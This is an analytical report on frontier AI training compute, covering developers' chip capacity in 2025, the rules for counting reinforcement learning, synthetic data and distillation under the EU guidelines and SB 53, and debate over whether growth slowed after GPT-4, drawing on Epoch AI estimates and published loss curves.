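Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. It counts the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta need many of their own chips for cloud customers or for recommending posts and advertisements.

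| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI bases its figure for OpenAI on the power capacity of the company's data centers, which OpenAI has disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI divides this power among the types of chip that Nvidia was selling in each period. As a check, it also converts OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 into a number of chips, which gives 1.64 million.

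The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity is weaker. The main source is an OpenAI memo to investors, which puts it at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. As a rival, OpenAI may have reasons to guess low, but Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a capacity below 1.4 gigawatts. Cheaper chips or capacity that Anthropic added late in the year could explain some of the gap between the two ratios.

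In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The later estimates in the table make this likely but not certain. They add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the 16 million in operation worldwide if chips take three months to install after sale. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were in operation, and the share was just over half.

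### Why capacity is not the size of a training run

In late 2025 xAI had the least computing power of the five, yet it had trained the largest known model, Grok 4. At 40% utilization, all of OpenAI's chips together could have performed 6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, about twelve times the total used to train Grok 4. But about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users, and most of the rest went to experiments and other research. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about 10% of that paid for the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI.

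A company's computing capacity can grow while its final training runs shrink. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

As a company's computing capacity grows, a large training run takes up a smaller share of it. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2025 would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". The 100,000 chips used for GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

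### Is training becoming more concentrated?

Training large models is becoming less concentrated if "large" means above a fixed amount of computing power. In March 2023, only OpenAI had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, eleven other organizations had probably done so too. Lee calculates that by the end of 2025, the largest data center could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month.

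Few organizations can train a model with close to the maximum computing power used so far, but there is no clear sign that their number is falling. When GPT-4 came out, only OpenAI and Google had known models within a factor of ten of its training compute. In mid-2025, five companies had models within a factor of ten of Grok-3: xAI, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, whose model was still in training. According to known figures for late 2026, only OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had models within a factor of ten of GPT-6 Astra. Google and Meta may well have had them too, since both had enough computing power.

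Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Developers can rent chips instead of owning them. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of the newer site.

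The price of a final run is therefore a better measure of the barrier to newcomers. A newcomer can save on experiments by copying methods that already work, but it still has to pay for the final run. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a final run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion.

Groups without a company's budget are limited to much smaller training runs. In September 2026 the Marin project began training a mixture-of-experts model on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history, although Apertus took more compute. With 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, the run needs about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as Google used for PaLM in 2022 and about a 400th of the figure for GPT-6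 Astra.

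## What counts as training compute since reasoning models appeared

Until 2024, it hardly mattered whether a model's training compute included post-training, because developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, according to Epoch AI. Including post-training would have added about 1%, which is much smaller than the error in most estimates. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) noted that there was no standard way to measure training compute, but thought the details were not critical while compute was growing fourfold a year. They mentioned one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining.

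This changed around September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers had found that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning, and that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. It also required far less additional compute, since tripling something that makes up 1% of the total adds only 2%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling it again would then double total training compute.

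### Reinforcement learning

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, often thousands of tokens long, to each question. A program scores the answers, for example by comparing the final result with a known solution, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes the usual 6N. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the compute if the developer trains the model on every answer, and about three quarters (20N out of 26N) if the developer keeps only one answer in ten.

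The learning step belongs in the total, since it changes the model's parameters just as pretraining does. Whether to include the compute used to write the answers is more debatable. Pretraining figures don't include the work of writing the training text, so counting the answers makes training compute look larger for a model that practises on its own text than for one that learns from human text. Outsiders also rarely know how many answers a model wrote. Still, it seems reasonable to count them, because the model would have nothing to learn from without them and writing more of them is one of the main ways to improve it. The same question applies to AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

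### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek has published enough to work out one case in detail. Its reasoning model R1, from January 2025, started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, pretraining took

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says this run used 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives only the number of chips and hours for the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first reasoning version, and then roughly another 80 hours on the same chips to train R1. The table converts all the chip-hours to FLOP at the average pretraining speed.

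| Stage | H800-hours | FLOP at pretraining speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, R1 | 41,000 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Preparing fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Total | 2,930,000 | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The last three stages add about 5% to the chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, they cost $294,000, the amount given in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

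Their share of the FLOP is probably smaller, because chips run less efficiently when a model is writing text. In a study of research spending, Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. (An appendix to the same study uses 1–10% for reinforcement learning, so nobody should lean on these numbers too heavily.)

Before DeepSeek published its training hours, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It assumed about 8,000 rounds of training, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. To do that much work in the hours DeepSeek reports, each chip would have needed to run at 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is above the peak speed Epoch AI assumed. The estimate was therefore too high, probably by a factor of five or more. Epoch AI had warned that the numbers of questions and answers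 came from an earlier DeepSeek project and were the biggest source of uncertainty.

### Grok 4

Reinforcement learning seems to have played a much larger part in training Grok 4. xAI reports in *Grok 4* (2025) that it ran this training "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before. But xAI doesn't give the number of operations, so any estimate of the total depends on how "pretraining scale" is interpreted.

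Suppose Grok 4's pretraining took as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If reinforcement learning took the same number of operations as pretraining, the total would be 9.2 × 10^26. If it instead took the same amount of time on the same chips, but at 10% utilization rather than pretraining's 40%, the total would be 5.8 × 10^26, much closer to the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI lists for Grok 4.

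R&D World quotes a much larger claim by Elon Musk, that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2. If he meant compute, that would be 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if xAI reused Grok-3's pretraining, the remaining operations would have taken the whole cluster about a year at 40% utilization, but Grok 4 came out five months after Grok-3. Musk may have been including better methods, since xAI also reports that its training became six times as efficient. Multiplying the 17-fold increase in Epoch AI's figures by six gives about 100, though that could be a coincidence.

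### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated. Generating this synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. If a model with N active parameters is trained on text from a model with 10N, each token takes 20N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting everything a developer spends on a model, including the creation of its data. Otherwise, a developer could move much of the work out of the training run and report a low total. But even full compute totals can differ between similar projects, because text from paid human writers costs a lot of money but uses no compute. They therefore recommend that laws set separate thresholds for cost and compute.

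The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, and a developer who collects it can't tell how much compute went into it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, but include it for data that a developer keeps private. The total also covers discarded text, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

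### Teacher models

Distillation is a harder case because a developer could train a huge "teacher" model, never release it, and sell a small imitation with a modest official compute total. Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series. The widely quoted cost of about $6 million for V3 excludes the cost of training that model.

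The costs DeepSeek has since published make this a weak example. All the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 would add only about 5% to V3's cost, although V3's teacher may have been an earlier version with its own costs. R1 also started from V3's pretrained parameters, so adding the two models' full totals would count that pretraining twice.

Counting teachers in full can also make the totals for small models very large. Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If a developer distilled a similar model from Llama 3.1 405B and counted the teacher, the total would be over 50 times as high. The developer may not even know the teacher's training compute, since the teacher may belong to a competitor. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, but MiniMax would have no way of knowing how much compute was used to train Claude.

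The European Commission's draft rules counted the compute used to train teacher models, according to Casper and colleagues, but the final guidelines exclude it. They still count the compute a teacher uses to generate private training data. Excluding the teacher's own training is reasonable for studying trends, as long as the teacher appears in the data as a separate model. The loophole remains for teachers that nobody outside the company knows about.

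### Reused base models

Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and turns it into three products, using another 10% of that compute for each. Each product's total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a fair measure of what went into it. But the three totals add up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company used only 5.2 × 10^25. The base model's compute therefore belongs in each product's total, but anyone adding up a company's compute should count it only once, as Epoch AI does in its study of research spending.

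Casper and colleagues would exempt base models that anyone can download, because the records for these models are often poor and every developer can start from them for free. They suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, for instance those from the previous six months. Without it, a company could publish a half-trained model and then leave that compute out of the finished version's total. The European Commission's counting rules have no such exemption and include the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds on.

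### Failed runs and experiments

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes about the widest definition possible. It covers every computation that could have changed the result, including data preparation and the computation behind any earlier models whose output the developer used.

A count that includes experiments better reflects the effort behind a model, since developers rarely get a large run right without testing first. DeepSeek, for example, tested its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters before training R1, and its published hours for R1 exclude those tests. But an experiment may help a dozen later models, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Two identical models could also have very different totals if one developer discovered a method by trial and error and the other read about it.

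The European Commission excludes from training compute any experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them. It also excludes safety tests and other evaluations, so developers have no reason to cut back on testing to stay below a threshold.

### The rules in use

California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, according to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The table compares this rule with the European rule for the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the rule for Epoch AI's database.

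| | Epoch AI's database | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, including a reused base model | yes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | in a separate column | yes | yes |
| Answers written during reinforcement learning | no specific rule | probably, as private synthetic data | no specific rule |
| Other private synthetic data | no specific rule | yes | no specific rule |
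| Training a teacher model | no specific rule | no | no specific rule |
| Failed experiments | no | no | no specific rule |

Epoch AI classes as fine-tuning a distinct phase of training that starts from a pretrained model. Under a strict reading, the reinforcement learning behind a reasoning model therefore belongs in the separate fine-tuning column. But Epoch AI's articles on GPT-5 and research spending include post-training in the final training run, so two of its figures for the same model may measure different things.

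The European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, allow developers' estimates of training compute to be off by up to 30%. For a model like R1, reinforcement learning changes the total by about 5%, well within that margin, but the choice of definition can make a much larger difference.

A hypothetical reasoning model has 40 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. Of those, 5 trillion came from a private teacher model, which generated 10 trillion tokens in total. The teacher has 200 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the reasoning model generated 5 trillion tokens and trained on them.

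| What the total includes | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the written answers | 1.6 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

The widest total is five times the narrowest. The model crosses the EU's threshold only because the Commission counts private synthetic data.

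### How much computing goes into final runs

All three rules leave out most of the computing that developers do for research. The best-known evidence is Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Press reports put the company's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the second figure was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which brought research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025 cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of that total.

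Both parts of this calculation are rough. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the rest of the year. For reasoning models such as o1, Epoch AI had to assume that the extra training took 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, total spending would be $7 billion, and final runs would make up about 7% of it. Still, final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to reach half of the $5 billion.

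Two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 22.6% of the $141 million spent by MiniMax and 12.3% of the $216 million spent by Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. Zhipu AI's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

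These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If final runs take 10% of the money and experiments achieve half the utilization of final runs, final runs account for about 18% of the FLOP.

Computing used for final training runs grows at the same rate as all research computing only if final runs' share of the total stays constant. If that share halved over three years while final runs grew fourfold a year, research computing would grow about fivefold a year. Nobody has published the share for a single company over several years, so the actual difference between the two growth rates is unknown.

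A trend based on pretraining alone can also understate growth in the compute used for final training runs. If pretraining compute doubles in a year while reinforcement learning compute rises from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute, the total for the run grows almost fourfold.

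## Whether frontier growth slowed after GPT-4

The compute used in the largest training runs stayed on a trend of fourfold growth a year until at least July 2025. Most of the best models of that period, however, used far less compute than the largest runs on that trend. Since then, the few available estimates have fallen below the trend, either because growth has slowed or because the largest runs are secret.

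### The case for a slowdown

According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A threefold increase over that period would be growth of less than 1.6x a year.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case. Epoch AI's median estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.4 times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, is estimated at around 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP based on hardware evidence. Even the low estimate for GPT-4.5, based on benchmark scores, is 6.4 × 10^25, which is above the median for GPT-5. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times as much compute for each whole-numbered GPT as for the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have taken about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 40 times Epoch's estimate.

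The estimate also assumes that reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining. If the total was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, pretraining took between 1.7 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI may have used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain GPT-4.

Epoch AI explains the drop mainly by the returns to post-training. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 should have produced a better model still, but Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had too little time and too few chips. Large models run slowly in the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, which makes experiments longer and more expensive, and OpenAI would also have needed more good tasks than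 it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. (GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at one.) A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

If this explanation is right, the slowdown had to be temporary. Developers could scale up post-training with little extra compute only while it made up a tiny part of the total. Epoch AI expected that advantage to last little more than a year. In September 2025 it forecast that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, but said the forecast could fail if pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks ran short.

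### The record holders

The argument against a slowdown depends on the largest models. The table compares the training compute of the largest known models with projections that start at GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and grow 4x or 5x a year.

| Date | Model | Estimate (FLOP) | 4x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 |
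| February 2025 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 8.8 × 10^26 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Spud, by early outside estimates | about 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^27 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5.6 × 10^27 |

Grok-3 was almost exactly on the 5x line and Grok 4 was just below the 4x line. As of mid-2025, the record-setting models alone showed no slowdown.

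They would have seen one at the start of that year, though. No known model used more training compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra for 14 months, and the record was only about a sixth of the 4x line just before a single release, Grok-3, closed the gap. In early December 2026, the 4x line stood at about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, less than four times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The current shortfall is smaller than the one Grok-3 closed, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change.

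Measuring from GPT-4's release date can also make later growth look faster, because OpenAI held the model back for seven months after training it. Training finished on 8 August 2022, according to a post shared by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and described in 新智元's Chinese news report *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*. If xAI released Grok 4 soon after training it, compute grew only about 3.0x a year between the ends of the two training runs, compared with 3.9x between the release dates. Other models have delays too, and the usual trends use release dates for all of them, so GPT-4's delay doesn't invalidate those trends. It does weaken any argument that depends on starting from GPT-4.

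### The largest model and the best one

The two cases are compatible, because one is about the best models and the other is about the largest. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies, according to Epoch AI. It therefore counts towards the trend for large models but not the one for state-of-the-art models.

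Better methods can make up for a smaller training run. GPT-5's estimated training compute was a tenth of Grok 4's, and Epoch AI attributes about a tenfold saving in compute to reasoning techniques.

OpenAI's own models show the same thing. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives their pretraining loss and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

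| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, as expected from its larger pretraining run. But o1 and o3 score higher than GPT-4.5, even though their pretrained models were hardly better than GPT-4o's.

Measuring how fast the largest training runs have grown requires looking at the largest models, regardless of how well they perform. The best models still matter for predicting future growth, because if smaller models keep outperforming larger ones, companies will have less reason to pay for record runs, and growth in the largest runs will eventually slow too.

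### The flagships of 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had new and apparently much larger models. OpenAI's had the code name Spud, and Anthropic's was Claude Mythos Preview, which cost users about five times as much as earlier Claude models. Outside analysts put the flagships of this generation at about 10^27 FLOP. They had no leaked totals, so they worked from the hardware that a leading company could have used, assuming a run of about three months at 40% utilization. With 130,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, for example, the calculation is:

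130,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP

Runs of this size were possible. At the end of 2025, the largest data center could do 20 or more GPT-4-sized runs a month, which adds up to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. Lee expected the largest site to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026 and to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. But these are estimates of what a company could have done with its chips, and it may have chosen to use them for something else.

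Growth apparently slowed at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, announced on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that some had used far less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish later clarified that the total also covers reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the web forum LessWrong.

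The announcement provides a check on the hardware method. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on the forum, writes in the same thread that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series. That is roughly what 50,000 H100s would perform in three months at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers. If the Opus 4 models of 2026 are among those McCandlish meant, the guess was at least three times too high. Nesov now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers and about half as many chips.

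Mythos Preview may still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov points out that the word "most" allows for exceptions, which could include Mythos and the Fable models that followed it. In one calculation he supposes that Fable 5, from June 2026, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be about a fifth of the early estimates' 4x line for April 2026 and less than Grok 4 took. The announcement also suggests that Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in May 2025, is too high. Anthropic could have used more compute for that model than for most of its successors, but this would be odd when its spending on compute was growing so quickly.

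The evidence points to a larger run at OpenAI. 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra was the company's largest training run and that OpenAI pretrained it at its Stargate site in Texas. The reported cluster of just over 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips is consistent with the figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP. Reaching the 4x line for September 2026 would have taken about 330,000 of these chips running for three months at 40% utilization, and reaching the 5x line would have taken about 720,000.

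Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6 was therefore right. GPT-6 Astra took about 20 times as much compute as the median estimate for GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. But GPT-5 was unusually small, so this jump is weak evidence about the longer trend. From the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, compute grew about fourfold in 18 months, or 2.4x a year, and from GPT-4 it grew about 3.0x a year. GPT-6 Astra used 48 times GPT-4's compute, about half of what GPT-5 would have used under the old pattern of a hundredfold increase.

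Before GPT-6 Astra came out, 新智元 passed on a leaker's claim that the model would have 10 trillion parameters and that a bigger one called Doug would follow around the end of the year. OpenAI has confirmed neither claim. A count of 10 trillion parameters is at least compatible with the compute figure. If one parameter in eight is active, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would cover about 130 trillion tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. However, 10 trillion was already a popular guess for 2026 models, and the leaker may only have been repeating it.

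Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next large model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At 4x growth a year, training compute increases by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks. Nesov expects the model to take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If Anthropic starts in January 2027 and trains for three months, the 4x trend would be at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP when training ends.

### The loss curves

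OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the compute behind these models, but both have recently published their pretraining loss. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist, and he proposed that developers use loss to agree on limits to the pace of progress. Two weeks later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's record. (Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish also led the 2020 study of scaling laws that related loss to compute.)

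To measure the loss, a developer gives the model text it did not see in training and records the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. The developer then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token, since e^(−0.904) is about 0.40. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest version of GPT-6, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to 47%.

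The table gives some of the values in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two records.

| Developer | Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
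| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower values don't mean that its models predict text better.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's record, which covers 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. The decline in Anthropic's loss has sped up less, from about 6% a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12% a year between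 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the unreleased model of November 2026, although these rates are rough because they come from only three points.

OpenAI's acceleration is also milder when measured between its largest models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than the smaller models around it, and that GPT-5.5 only returned to about the same level. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.07 a year, less than half as fast as METR's second line. Part of the sharp bend therefore comes from OpenAI's return to large models after a series of small ones.

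The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, so training on more code could lower the loss without making a model better at much else. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not be adjusted for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and GPT-4o's loss would look too high next to GPT-4's. That would hide some progress in 2023 and 2024 and make the later acceleration look larger. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's whole shape could be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and it would be a strange coincidence if a measurement error appeared just as OpenAI began to train much larger models.

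### Why loss can't reveal the compute

A lower loss can come from more compute, better training methods or better data. The scaling laws of 2020 show how the three get mixed up. In that study, loss was proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, for models trained with the same methods and the same kind of data. If a developer improves the methods and data so that each operation does E times as much good, the loss behaves as if the developer had used E times the compute:

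loss ∝ (C × E)^(−0.05)

Only the product C × E appears in the formula. Going from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would require this product to grow by

(0.876 ÷ 0.761)^(1/0.05) ≈ 17

GPT-6.2 Astra's compute is not public, so the table uses 10^27 FLOP, the rounded figure for GPT-6 Astra. How the 17 divides between compute and everything else then depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is right.

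| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Growth in compute | Growth left for methods and data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, from hardware | 3.8x | 4.3x |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, from benchmark scores | 16x | 1.1x |

The same two losses are consistent with both estimates. Methods and data improved about 2.4x a year, an ordinary rate, if the hardware estimate is right, but hardly at all if the benchmark estimate is right.

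The 17-fold estimate is uncertain because the exponent comes from small models and ordinary web text, and the right exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different. With an exponent of −0.07, the product would have to grow only about 7.5-fold. This simple formula also ignores the tokens that no model can predict.

Experiments confirm that models can reach the same level of performance with very different amounts of compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they could not compare losses fairly, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer datasets were worth a 12-fold increase in compute and the newer methods a 3.7-fold increase, for a combined gain of about 44-fold,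 or 1.9x a year. The gains from data and methods hardly depended on each other.

These results may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han think that small models gain more from carefully chosen text because they have little room to store what they learn. They also argue that better methods helped mainly by keeping training from breaking down as models and clusters grew, which made very large runs possible. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit. If so, better methods and larger runs are not separate explanations, since better methods can make larger runs possible.

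The startup Magic reported a bigger saving at a larger scale in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It says it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. This is about half the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If a small company can do this, a low loss alone is weak evidence of a huge training run.

### A delayed scale-up or faster research

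One explanation for OpenAI's falling loss, given by the forum commenter gw in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that the company had fallen behind and then caught up. OpenAI failed to increase the size of its pretraining runs for about two years, while its supply of chips and its stock of research results kept growing. Brockman described Spud as two years of research arriving at once, and it appeared around March 2026, when METR's line bends. The pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, which is long enough for a large run of three or four months. On this view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then trained larger models in quick succession because it already had the chips.

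This explanation fits the compute estimates well. By those estimates, GPT-5 was small and GPT-6 was large, so research in between need not have been unusually fast. The explanation also suggests that METR's second line has the wrong shape, because a one-time jump spread over a few months looks like a steep slope if the data end soon afterwards. The bent and broken lines fitted to the slowdown around 2018 have the same problem. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that anyone with a more dramatic one should have to rule it out first.

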